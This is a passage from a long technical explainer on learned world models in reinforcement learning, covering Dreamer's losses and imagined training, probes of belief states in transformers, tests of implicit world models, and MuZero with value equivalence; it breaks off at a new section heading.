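Ideally, training would maximise the probability that the model gives to the observations in the data. Computing that probability means summing over every possible sequence of latents, which is not feasible with neural networks. PlaNet therefore maximises a lower bound on its logarithm:

$$\ln p(o_{1:T} \mid a_{1:T}) \;\ge\; \sum_t \Big( \mathbb{E}_q[\ln p(o_t \mid h_t, z_t)] - \mathbb{E}_q\big[\mathrm{KL}(q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t) \,\|\, p(z_t \mid h_t))\big] \Big)$$

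The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second subtracts the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how far the posterior is from the prior and is zero when they match. DreamerV3 turns the bound into a loss to minimise, adds the reward and continue predictions, and splits the KL term in two:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}$$

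$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = -\ln p(o_t \mid h_t, z_t) - \ln p(r_t \mid h_t, z_t) - \ln p(c_t \mid h_t, z_t)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} = \max\!\big(1, \mathrm{KL}[\mathrm{sg}(q) \,\|\, p]\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}} = \max\!\big(1, \mathrm{KL}[q \,\|\, \mathrm{sg}(p)]\big)$$

Here $c_t$ is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it ends. The operator sg ("stop gradient") treats the expression in its brackets as fixed, so training adjusts only the other distribution.

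The first part of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$ is the reconstruction loss, which for images amounts to a squared error over the pixels. It forces the state to keep whatever is needed to redraw the current image, and large objects affect the loss more than small ones. The loss doesn't require the state to keep a pole's speed, because the encoder receives the current image and the pole's angle is enough to redraw it.

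The *dynamics loss* $\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}}$ trains the memory and the prior to predict the next latent. A model that ignored the pole's speed would predict the next angle badly and so have a higher loss. The same term encourages the memory to retain information about a cart that has left the picture, if the cart is likely to come back before the training sequence ends.

The *representation loss* $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}$ instead moves the posterior towards the prior. It encourages the encoder to leave out details the model could not have predicted, such as flickering static on a background screen. On its own, it would favour a latent that never changed, because such a latent is perfectly predictable. The low weight of 0.1 and the threshold of 1 guard against this.

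For example, suppose the posterior is certain of a code to which the prior gave a probability of 0.1. The KL divergence is $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$, which is above the threshold, so both terms are active and mainly train the prior to predict better. If the prior had given the code a probability of 0.5, the divergence would be $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, which is below the threshold, so training would concentrate on the prediction loss instead.

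Since the corridor's load affects no observation, only the reward part of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$ gives the memory a reason to record it.

The KL terms train predictions only one step ahead. A perfect one-step model would also predict many steps perfectly, but a network of limited size may not. Hafner and colleagues added a loss on longer predictions to PlaNet, which helped several designs, although their final agent did well without it.

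### Training a policy in imagination

PlaNet chooses actions by planning instead of using a policy network. Before every action, it samples many possible action sequences, runs each one through the prior, and adds up the predicted rewards. It then samples new sequences close to the best ones, repeats this several times, takes the first action of the resulting plan, and plans again after the next image. PlaNet uses the decoder only during training. Planning without reconstructing images saves a lot of computation because the planner considers thousands of sequences at every step.

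Dreamer does this work during training instead of when the agent acts. It has an *actor*, a network that chooses actions, and a *critic*, which predicts the return from each state. Both learn from imagined trajectories, each of which starts from a state in Dreamer's recorded experience. At each step, the actor picks an action, the memory updates, the prior predicts the next latent without an image, and the reward head predicts the reward. DreamerV3 repeats this for 16 steps.

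Sixteen steps is short for most tasks. With DreamerV3's discount factor of 0.997, a reward that arrives just after the imagined trajectory ends still counts for about 0.95 of its full value. The critic fills in what lies beyond. Working backwards from the last imagined state, where the estimate is the critic's own value $v_T$, Dreamer computes

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma c_t\big[(1-\lambda)\,v_{t+1} + \lambda R_{t+1}\big]$$

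The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the estimate relies on the imagined rewards rather than on the critic's value for the next state.

Suppose a loaded agent starts an imagined trajectory in the fourth cell of the corridor, with $\lambda = 1$ and a discount factor of 0.95. It steps right to the unloading end, earning nothing, then steps left and earns 1 for the drop-off. The agent is now unloaded in the fourth cell, and a well-trained critic values this state at 4.62. The return is 0.95 × (1 + 0.95 × 4.62) ≈ 5.12. With an untrained critic that gave every state a value of 0, the return would be only 0.95.

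The critic learns to predict these returns. The actor learns to make an action more likely if its return exceeded the critic's estimate and less likely if it fell short. A small bonus for randomness encourages the actor to explore. In the real environment, the agent samples actions from the actor without looking ahead.

Everything the actor learns in this way depends on the prior. *Probabilistic Dreaming for World Models* (2026) points out that Dreamer also follows only one sampled latent from each starting point, even though it has learned a distribution. The paper's variant adds probabilistic methods, such as tracking several sampled states. In a simulated game of tag, it improved the score by 4.5% and reduced the variance between episodes by 28%.

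### From PlaNet to Dreamer 4

PlaNet learned simulated control tasks from images with about 200 times less interaction, on average, than A3C, which has no world model. Like PlaNet, the first Dreamer was limited to continuous control. DreamerV2 surpassed human performance on Atari games. DreamerV3 used one fixed configuration on more than 150 tasks in eight domains and matched or beat methods designed for each domain. In a set of three-dimensional mazes and puzzles, it performed better after 100 million frames than two other agents did after a billion.

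DreamerV3's best-known result is in the video game Minecraft, where finding a diamond requires obtaining 12 items in sequence and takes an experienced player about 20 minutes. DreamerV3 was the first algorithm to learn to do this without human examples or a graded series of easier tasks. Every trained agent found diamonds within 100 million steps, and each took nine days to train on a single graphics processor. The game was somewhat easier than the ordinary version because crafting an item took a single action and blocks broke faster.

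Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, removed both the shortcuts and the practice. Dreamer 4 controls the game with a mouse and keyboard and learns only from 2,541 hours of recorded human play. Its training has three phases:

- A *tokenizer*, an autoencoder for video, learns to compress each frame and redraw it, with parts of the input hidden. A second network then learns to predict the compressed frames from past frames and actions.
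- The prediction network gains reward and policy heads, which learn from the recordings.
- The policy head improves by reinforcement learning on imagined trajectories, while the rest of the world model stays fixed.

Dreamer 4 was the first agent to find a diamond in Minecraft after learning only from recordings, though it did so in only 0.7% of 1,000 hour-long episodes. It made an iron pickaxe, an earlier step toward the diamond, in 29% of episodes, compared with 11% for a pretrained vision-language model that was further trained to imitate players. People playing inside Dreamer 4's world model completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier Minecraft world model.

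Dreamer 4 replaces the recurrent state-space model with a transformer, a network that can look back over earlier inputs. Instead of keeping a memory vector, it processes the last 192 frames, or 9.6 seconds of play. This window is much longer than those of earlier Minecraft models, but like any fixed window, it can leave out earlier information such as the corridor's load.

Recent work has focused on model errors and computational demands. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes World-VLA-Loop, which feeds data from the updated policy back into the world model, because a fixed model fails most often in the states that the updated policy starts to visit. Another system, Horizon Imagination, generates several future observations in parallel to make longer imagined trajectories computationally practical.

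### What the latent keeps and loses

A latent state lets these agents represent the causes of their observations compactly. For example, a model can predict thousands of pixels over many frames from a few numbers for the angle and speed of a pole. The latent state can also represent objects that are out of sight. To predict where a hidden cart will reappear, a model needs something similar to *object permanence*, which is what developmental psychologists call an infant's understanding that objects still exist when hidden.

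The third advantage is transfer. Most of what the latent captures does not depend on the task, so an agent can reuse it when the reward changes. Dreamer 4 also applied what it learned about actions in one setting to others. Hafner and colleagues trained it on video from all three of Minecraft's dimensions but included the players' actions only for the ordinary Overworld. In the other two dimensions, it still achieved 76% to 80% of the gain in prediction accuracy that full action data would have brought. However, a model trained only on Overworld video made poor predictions in those dimensions.

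However, reconstruction uses model capacity on whatever fills the image, even if it is unimportant. Hauri and Zenke (2026) give this as their reason for replacing reconstruction with the prediction of internal representations in *Dreamer-CDP*. Reconstruction can also miss small objects that matter a great deal. An object covering four pixels takes up about 0.1% of a 64 × 64 image, so a model can leave it out with hardly any increase in its loss.

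Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, show this happening to the ball in Pong. They trained DreamerV3 and four other agents, froze their world models, and watched what the models generated when an outside player took control. Balls vanished, changed direction for no reason, or went through paddles. They then trained new policies from scratch inside the frozen models. In the real game, DreamerV3's original agent lost by an average of 5.5 points, while the new policy lost by 20.9 out of a possible 21. Policies trained inside DreamerV3's frozen models also did worse than the original agents in 23 of 26 Atari games.

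With all else equal, putting extra weight on reconstructing the ball raised the score of policies that learned from the images of a frozen DreamerV3 model from −19.2 to −13.4. Results also improved for three of the other four models. This suggests that the pixel loss had given the ball too little weight. But the policies still lost heavily, and a person had to decide that the ball was important.

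The original agents played much better than one would expect from their models. To explain this, Lu and colleagues propose that a world model needs to be accurate only near what the agent is currently doing, because the agent keeps correcting it with new experience. When they froze the model partway through training, DreamerV3 got worse, which fits this explanation, but one of the other agents did not.

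Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, found a similar gap in much simpler settings: a pendulum, a pole on a cart, and an arm with two joints. They call a latent model *faithful* if it meets two conditions. Different states of the environment must have different latents, and predicting in latent space must give the same result as letting the environment change and then encoding it. If $r$ maps a true state to its latent, $f$ is the true transition and $\hat f$ the learned one, the second condition is

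$$\hat f(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a))$$

DreamerV3 could do its tasks despite badly violating this condition. With images as input, its predictions for the pole drifted from the real trajectory within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds. Two models trained without reconstruction were not faithful either, so the decoder cannot be the only cause.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also trained small networks, called *probes*, to predict physical quantities from the latents. In most cases, the error was 0–7% of what a probe would get from shuffled data for positions, and 3–22% for velocities. This is consistent with DreamerV3's loss, which trains the latent to encode position directly, through the reconstruction of every image, but velocity only through its effect on the next latent. Drift also does less harm when Dreamer is acting than in the test, because the actor receives a latent corrected by a new image at every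 step.

### Arbitrary labels and rival models

Suppose a model did meet both conditions. Its latent would still not have to contain a number for position and another for velocity. Take any reversible map $M$ and replace each latent $z$ by $M(z)$. The dynamics network and the decoder $D$ can undo the change:

$$\hat f'(z', a) = M\big(\hat f(M^{-1}(z'), a)\big), \qquad D'(z') = D\big(M^{-1}(z')\big)$$

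Two models can store different latent states and still predict exactly the same images. For example, one model could store a cart's position and velocity as 3 and 1. Another could store their sum and difference, 4 and 2, and recover the position as (4 + 2)/2 = 3. After one step, the cart's position is 4 and its velocity is still 1, so the first model stores 4 and 1 and the second stores 5 and 3.

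Dreamer's loss is the same for models whose latent states differ only by a reversible change. The reconstruction error is equal, and applying the same change to the prior and posterior does not alter the KL divergence between them. Training may still favor latents that the networks can express or learn more easily, but swapping two codes of a categorical latent affects neither the loss nor this ease. A code that means "near the left wall" in one training run may therefore mean something else in the next.

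Researchers call a latent *identifiable* if every model that fits the training criterion recovers the true variables, up to a known ambiguity such as a rotation. Identifiability requires strong assumptions. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) proves that, for linear dynamics, training can recover the latent state and the effect of actions up to a rotation or reflection. The proof assumes that the images determine the state and that the agent's actions vary even when the state is the same. Without that variation, it is impossible to tell from the data what an action did and what would have happened anyway.

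Even a rotation of the latent state can mix every true variable into every learned one. *DSReg* (2026) proposes a way to recover the individual variables, up to their order and sign, without a decoder. *Back to Parsimonious Latents* (2026) proves the weaker result that the latent as a whole matches the true state up to a reversible change, with a closer match, up to scaling, mixing and shifting, only for the part aligned with the task.

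Two of these assumptions are doubtful for an agent like Dreamer. The first is that the data are varied. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026), which studies a method that predicts latents instead of images, found that the true variables of the two-jointed arm were identifiable when the arm moved at random but not when it pursued a goal. Dreamer's data come from an actor that increasingly pursues a goal. The second assumption is that an observation determines the state. *Rethinking State Disentanglement in Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that this is generally false in POMDPs, and it is false in the corridor, where three cells look alike. The paper proposes identifying the belief state instead, which leaves open which latent states the belief should be about.

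The five-state and ten-state corridor models fit the same observations, but they differ in more than their labels, because no reversible map turns the first into the second. *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations* (2026) argues more generally that accurate prediction does not ensure that a latent matches the physical or causal state. It describes this problem as especially serious in science, where people want to intervene on causes as well as forecast.

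### Designed states and learned states

A POMDP written by a designer and one learned by Dreamer can have the same mathematical form, but what their states represent is determined in different ways.

| | Designed POMDP | Learned latent model |
|---|---|---|
| What a state means | The designer names it | People infer it from when it occurs and what it predicts |
| Differences that no observation reveals | Present if the designer includes them | Encouraged only if reward or another training signal depends on them |
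| Rewarding a delivery | The designer writes a rule about "loaded" | The reward head learns from examples of reward |
| A gripper that starts to drop items | The belief stays wrong until a person changes the model | Further training with rewards can correct the model |

The learned model has the advantage in the last row, which shows the kind of correction Sutton wants an agent to make for itself. The third row shows a drawback for the designer, who can't write "reward the agent for unloading" as a rule over learned codes without first finding out which codes, if any, stand for the load.

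The decoder only partly helps with this. It turns each latent into an image that a person can look at, and Hafner and colleagues use it to display what Dreamer 4 imagines. In this sense, a latent that the decoder always draws as a tilted pole is about the pole. But the decoder links latents only to pixels, so a real pole and a perfect video of one would get the same latent. The load would never appear in the image. To find it in the memory, someone would have to train a probe on examples labeled "loaded" and "unloaded", and those labels would have to come from outside the agent's observations.

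## What predicting observations reveals about hidden causes

Dreamer has a latent state by design. Many other systems, including language models, are trained only to predict the next item in a sequence. Researchers have tested whether these systems learn to represent hidden states anyway, and the results seem to conflict.

### Causal states

*Computational mechanics*, a physics-derived approach to structure in random processes, assigns two histories to the same *causal state* if they imply the same probability distribution over futures. In *Computational Mechanics*, Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) prove that causal states are the unique simplest summary of the past that loses no predictive power. By "causal" they mean only that one kind of event regularly follows another.

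Histories can be grouped in the same way for an agent that acts, if they are compared by the probabilities of future observations given the agent's actions. A loaded and an unloaded agent in the same corridor cell are then in the same causal state. The probabilities of the core tests serve as coordinates for these groups, because two histories share a causal state exactly when every core test has the same probability after both.

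### Beliefs as points in a triangle

Suppose a process produces a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. It has three hidden states, one for each place in the cycle. An observer who knows this pattern but starts watching partway through can use Bayes' rule to work out where the process is in the cycle.

| Digits seen | Fixed 0 is next | Fixed 1 is next | Random digit is next | Chance that the next digit is 0 | Chance that the one after is 0 |
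|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses this example and plots each belief as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. The observer starts at the centre, moves to an edge, and reaches a corner after at most three digits. Three of the seven beliefs give the next digit a 1/2 chance of being 0, but they give different probabilities for the digit after that. A system that kept only its next-digit prediction would treat these three beliefs as the same and make mistakes one step later.

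The main experiment used a process called Mess3, which also has three hidden states. At each step, it stays in its current state 90% of the time. It then produces a letter, which matches the state it is now in 85% of the time. Each letter changes the observer's belief about the hidden state but never makes it certain. The possible beliefs form a fractal, a shape that contains smaller and smaller copies of itself. Predicting the letters perfectly requires infinitely many causal states, even though only three hidden states generate them.

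### Belief states inside transformers

Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the next letter of Mess3. It had four layers and represented each position in the sequence with 64 numbers. For every possible input, they calculated the correct belief and used linear regression to look for it in those 64 numbers. The fractal appeared on a two-dimensional plane in the 64-dimensional space.

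The pattern emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when they fitted the regression to 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the fitted points collapsed into the centre of the triangle, so the regression could not have produced the fractal by itself.

In Mess3, every belief gives a different next-letter prediction, so the network might have represented only its predictions. Shai and colleagues tried a second process, which produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many with the same next-bit prediction. Distances inside the network closely matched distances between beliefs, with an $R^2$ (the share of variation explained) of 0.95, compared with only 0.31 for distances between next-bit predictions. The network represented distinctions that did not yet affect its predictions,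 although they appeared only when the researchers combined all the layers.

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, combined the outputs of five parallel hidden processes into single tokens. Tracking the processes jointly would take 242 dimensions, while tracking each separately takes 10, and the network used about 10. When the researchers linked the processes, so that separate tracking lost accuracy, the network still learned to track them separately first. Two of the five processes came from a wider class that includes Jaeger's probability clock, in which a state need not be a distribution over hidden states. The regression recovered those states too, so "predictive state" may describe what these networks represent better than "belief".

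*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes a later, more realistic test in which a language model wrote ordinary text while researchers steered its internal activity to follow a hidden Markov chain. Transformers trained on the text represented beliefs about the chain.

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six existing language models without further training. They gave each model 20,000 letters from each of 40 hidden Markov processes, 30 of them newly designed. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, linear regression recovered the beliefs about the hidden state with a peak $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99.

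Balcells and colleagues also replaced the belief represented at the last ten positions with a different one. The model's next prediction then matched the new belief, but inserting a random belief did not produce this match. This is stronger evidence than regression alone because it shows that the represented belief affects the output. However, they chose processes that the models could predict well, and even on these, their main model was typically only about as accurate as a rule that uses the last three to five letters. The experiments also do not show whether the extra information in a belief, beyond what is needed to predict the next letter, influences later predictions.

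### Taxi directions and the map of Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on directions for taxi trips in Manhattan. Each sequence contained a start, a destination and a list of moves such as "north" or "east". The hidden structure was a street map with 4,580 intersections.

The models did very well on the usual measures. Almost every turn they predicted was legal, and a probe could usually identify the current intersection. The model trained on shortest paths generated the shortest possible route 97% of the time.

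Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the models treated places consistently. If two routes reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination, the model should allow the same continuations after both. If two routes lead to different situations and a continuation is legal after only one of them, the model should allow it only after that route. The researchers also forced detours by replacing some of the model's turns with other legal turns.

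| Measure (1 is perfect) | Trained on shortest paths | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted turns that are legal | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Probe identifies the intersection | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Same situation treated alike | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Different situations told apart | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes with 10% random detours | 0.08 | 1.00 |

The map the researchers reconstructed from the random-walk model's routes contained streets that pointed in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. Occasional errors did not cause these flaws, because when the researchers added errors to correct routes at the model's own error rate, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one.

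A model can score well on predicting legal moves without tracking the state of the game. In one simple game, players drop disks into seven columns that each hold 1,000 disks, until all the columns are full. A program that always gives every column a probability of 1/7 predicts a legal move in more than 99% of positions, although it stores nothing about the board.

### Orbits and the law of gravity

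In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. They then trained it further (*fine-tuned* it) to predict the gravitational force on a planet. A model that already relied on Newton's mechanics should have learned this easily.

The model's predictions were poor. The researchers searched for the formula that best fitted those predictions in each of five samples of solar systems, and found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. When they gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search on its predictions found the correct law every time.

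The fine-tuning data included two forces from each test orbit, which is enough to account for the masses. The model's failure therefore can't be explained by the fact that a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit and could hardly be learned from positions. The researchers also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, where each visibly moves the other, and the best formula was still wrong.

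The same study included an agent moving along a line of five positions, much like the corridor, where the three middle positions allow the same next moves. The transformer scored 0.71 at distinguishing positions with different legal moves, but 0.63 when the legal moves were the same. For the board game Othello, the scores were 0.63 and 0.46. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to reconstruct the Othello board, it often got the board wrong but the legal moves right. These models therefore tend to treat situations that allow the same next moves as the same, even if they differ later.

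In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the orbit failure to the input format. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and had to learn which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, added noise during training, and varied how many past positions the network could use.

A network given only two positions represented the force almost exactly ($R^2$ of 0.999), which resembles Newton's account of orbits. A network given 100 positions represented the force less well (about 0.9) but the shape of the ellipse almost exactly (0.998), which resembles Kepler's account. The second network also made better long-range predictions, so choosing the network that predicted better would not have selected the Newtonian one. In these simulations the force depended only on a planet's position, so both networks had enough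 information to calculate it. They differed in which quantities were easy to read out.

### How both results can hold

A probe can detect information in a model's activations, and the tests by Vafa and colleagues check whether the model uses that information consistently. In the taxi study, a probe identified the intersection 99% of the time in the model trained on random walks, yet the model treated different routes to the same situation alike only half the time. Its activations may also have contained traces of the route taken, which a probe can ignore but which can still change the next prediction.

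The architecture matters too. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that a transformer can look up earlier tokens, so it does not need to compress the past into one state. They prove a theorem for transformers that matches Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi's. If a state predicts the next token correctly and can be updated from that token alone, it is sufficient for predicting the whole future. Ordinary training does not enforce the second condition. This is consistent with the five-position experiment, where the transformer did consistently worse than networks that carry a state forward from step to step.

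The taxi task was also much larger, with about 21 million combinations of intersection and destination, compared with three to five hidden states in the processes used in Shai and colleagues' 2024 experiments. Shortest paths also contain little information about what happens after a wrong turn, which probably explains why random walks gave better results.

### What perfect prediction leaves open

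If prediction were exact, the conflict would disappear. The probability of any future is a product of one-step predictions:

$$\Pr(o_1 \dots o_k \mid h) = \Pr(o_1 \mid h)\,\Pr(o_2 \mid h o_1) \cdots \Pr(o_k \mid h o_1 \dots o_{k-1})$$

If a system gives the right probabilities for the next observation after every possible history, those probabilities determine the probability of every future, and therefore the causal states. An agent's model must also give the right probabilities after actions the agent would never normally choose.

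Predicting observations exactly does not identify a unique hidden-state model. Shai and colleagues note that infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same process, and the five-state and ten-state corridor models give the same predictions. Even the predictive state can be identified only up to an invertible change of coordinates, as in spectral learning. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) shows this for language models.

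Extra assumptions can narrow the choice. *Identifiability of finite-state ε-machines from finite summaries* (2026) describes a theorem by Gassiat, Cleynen and Robin that the probabilities of three consecutive observations determine a hidden Markov model up to the names of its states. The theorem assumes that the number of states is known, the transition matrix has full rank, and no state's observation probabilities are a weighted sum of the others'. The ten-state corridor model fails the last condition, as it did for core tests. Anyone who assumes that condition therefore rules out differences like the load without checking whether they exist.

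Imperfect prediction may determine much less, and, as in the disk game, a high accuracy score does not show how much is missing.

Observation-grounded and latent-state models therefore differ less than they first appear to. If a hidden difference affects future observations, an exact predictor must track it, even if the predictor wasn't designed with a latent state. A latent model trained on the same observations has no evidence of hidden differences that don't affect observations, such as the load.

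A designer can use latent states to choose between models that make the same predictions on the available data. Kepler's ellipses and Newton's forces both describe the orbit of an undisturbed planet, but only Newton's laws predict how a spacecraft's orbit changes when it fires its engine. An agent could therefore tell the two models apart by controlling the engine, but not by only watching planets.

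## Models trained to predict reward and value: MuZero and value equivalence

Some researchers train world models to predict reward and value, and leave observations out of the training error, because an agent can choose between two actions by knowing which is better, without predicting what it will observe after each. The best-known example is MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari games without being given their rules (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*).

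### Three learned functions

MuZero's model consists of three neural networks:

- The *representation function* $h$ turns the observations so far into a latent state, $s^0 = h(o_1, \dots, o_t)$.
- The *dynamics function* $g$ takes a latent state and a possible action, and returns a predicted reward and the next latent state, $(\hat r^k, s^k) = g(s^{k-1}, a^k)$.
- The *prediction function* $f$ takes a latent state and returns move probabilities and a value, $(\hat p^k, \hat v^k) = f(s^k)$.

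The superscript counts imagined steps. In training, MuZero picks a moment $t$ from a recorded game, encodes the observations up to that moment, and feeds the dynamics function the next $K = 5$ actions that the agent really took. The loss compares the predictions at each step with what happened:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K}\Big[\ell^p(\pi_{t+k}, \hat p^k) + \ell^v(y_{t+k}, \hat v^k)\Big] + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell^r(r_{t+k}, \hat r^k) + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

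Here $r_{t+k}$ is the real reward and $\pi_{t+k}$ is the move probabilities that MuZero's search produced at step $t+k$. The value target $y_{t+k}$ is the final result in a board game. In Atari, it is the sum of the next few discounted rewards plus a discounted estimate of the rewards after those. The last term keeps the network's weights $\theta$ small.

MuZero trains its three networks together, so the latent states can take whatever form gives the best predictions of reward, value and moves. It has no decoder, and its loss has no term that compares a latent state with an observation or with the true state of the environment. A latent state can therefore leave out most of the screen without being penalised for the omission.

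In the corridor, this loss favours storing the load in the latent state. The policy term penalises merging $L_3$ and $U_3$ into one latent state because they require opposite moves. The reward term also penalises this, because an agent that walks right from the middle cell earns a reward on the third step only if it was loaded.

### Planning with the model

MuZero chooses a move by *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of possible futures one branch at a time. The root is the latent state for the current situation. Each *simulation* follows actions down the tree until it reaches one that the search has not tried from that point. The dynamics function then computes the new latent state and reward, and the prediction function estimates that state's value and move probabilities. The search uses these results to update the estimates for every action on the path.

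On the way down, the search takes the action with the highest score

$$Q(s,a) + c\,\hat p(a \mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

where $Q$ is the current estimate of the action's value, $N$ counts how often the search has tried it, and $c$ is about 1.25. Suppose the search has tried one move eight times, with an estimated value of 0.5 and a predicted probability of 0.8. It has tried another move once, with a value of 0.6 and a probability of 0.2. The scores are 0.5 + 1.25 × 0.8 × 3/9 ≈ 0.83 and 0.6 + 1.25 × 0.2 × 3/2 ≈ 0.98, so the search tries the second move next.

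MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari, then picks a move to play with a probability that depends on how often the search tried it. Those counts also become the policy target in the loss, so the prediction function learns to predict the search's results.

MuZero matched the earlier program AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, even though AlphaZero was given the rules. Across 57 Atari games, MuZero's median score was 2,041% of a human tester's, compared with 1,921% for R2D2, the best earlier agent, which had no world model. MuZero beat R2D2 in 42 of them.

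### Two models with the same values

A model that predicts the right values need not predict the right events. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this precise. Their definition uses the *Bellman update*, which applies the right-hand side of the Bellman equation to any function $v$ of the state:

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(s,A) + \gamma v(S')\big]$$

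The action $A$ comes from the policy $\pi$, and the next state $S'$ comes from the model. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$ if they give the same update $\mathcal{T}_\pi v$ for every $\pi$ in $\Pi$ and every $v$ in $\mathcal{V}$.

An agent starts in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid. Entering the top right corner earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and the discount factor is 0.9. In the true environment, "up" moves the agent from the start to the square above. A model of this environment is identical except that "up" moves the agent from the start to the square on the right.

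| | True environment | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| "Up" from the start leads to | the square above | the square on the right |
| Steps from there to the goal | 3 | 3 |
| Optimal value of that square | 0.9² = 0.81 | 0.9² = 0.81 |
| Value of going up from the start | 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729 | 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729 |

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains only the optimal value function, the two models are equivalent for every policy. An agent that planned with the second model would also act optimally, even though it would mispredict which states it would reach.

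The models are no longer equivalent if we add the value function of a worse policy, one that always goes up in the left-hand column and takes a shortest path everywhere else. In the true environment, an agent following this policy from the start gets stuck in the top left corner and earns nothing. In the second model, its first move takes it out of the left-hand column, so the policy appears to be worth 0.729.

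### How the class of equivalent models shrinks

Adding policies or functions can only remove models from the equivalent class. A function that is a weighted sum of functions already in $\mathcal{V}$ removes none, much as a redundant test adds nothing to a PSR. If the rewards are known, Grimm and colleagues prove that the class has at most

$$|S|\,\big(|S||A| - mk\big)$$

dimensions, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $m$ is the number of independent policies and $k$ the number of independent functions. The dimensions count the ways in which the transition probabilities can still vary.

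The grid has nine states and four actions. With four policies, one for each action, the limit is 324 − 36$k$, where $k$ is the number of independent functions. At nine functions the limit is zero, and only the true model remains. With a single policy the limit never falls below 243, because one policy is not enough to determine what all four actions do.

In general, only the true model remains once the policies together cover every action in every state and the functions can be combined to form any function of the state. If the agent's networks cannot express that model, none remains. But an agent that can only represent values as weighted sums of 20 features loses nothing by using a model that predicts those 20 features correctly.

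### When a less accurate model plans better

Models are usually fitted by *maximum likelihood*, which makes the observed transitions as probable as possible. When a model is too simple to fit every transition accurately, this method can use its limited capacity on details that matter little for planning. Grimm and colleagues give an example with three states. Entering state 1 always earns a reward of 1, and states 2 and 3 always lead back to state 1, so the agent should stay in state 1 as often as possible. The model must assign equal probability to states 1 and 3 after any action taken in state 1.

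| Chance of moving from state 1 to states 1, 2 and 3 | Action $a$ | Action $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| True environment | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |
| Value equivalence | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |

An agent planning with the maximum-likelihood model would wrongly choose $b$. With the other model, it would choose $a$, even though that model predicts that $a$ often leads to state 3, which it never does, and never leads to state 2, which it actually does 40% of the time.

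Grimm and colleagues also compared the two methods on data from a million random moves in each of several small environments. In Four Rooms, the agent crosses a building of 68 squares. In Catch, which has 250 states, it moves a paddle under falling balls. They limited the models' complexity and tested the resulting policies. Over 30 runs, value equivalence produced better policies than maximum likelihood in Four Rooms and Catch at every setting they report in the main comparison, with the largest gains for the simplest models.

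The value-equivalent models had an advantage in that comparison because the researchers calculated the exact values of random policies from the true environment, which a real agent could not do. A second comparison used only functions that the agent could represent without such help. Value equivalence still did much better, including in Cart-pole, a task of balancing a pole on a cart, where both the model and the value function were neural networks.

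### Value-aware model learning and random outcomes

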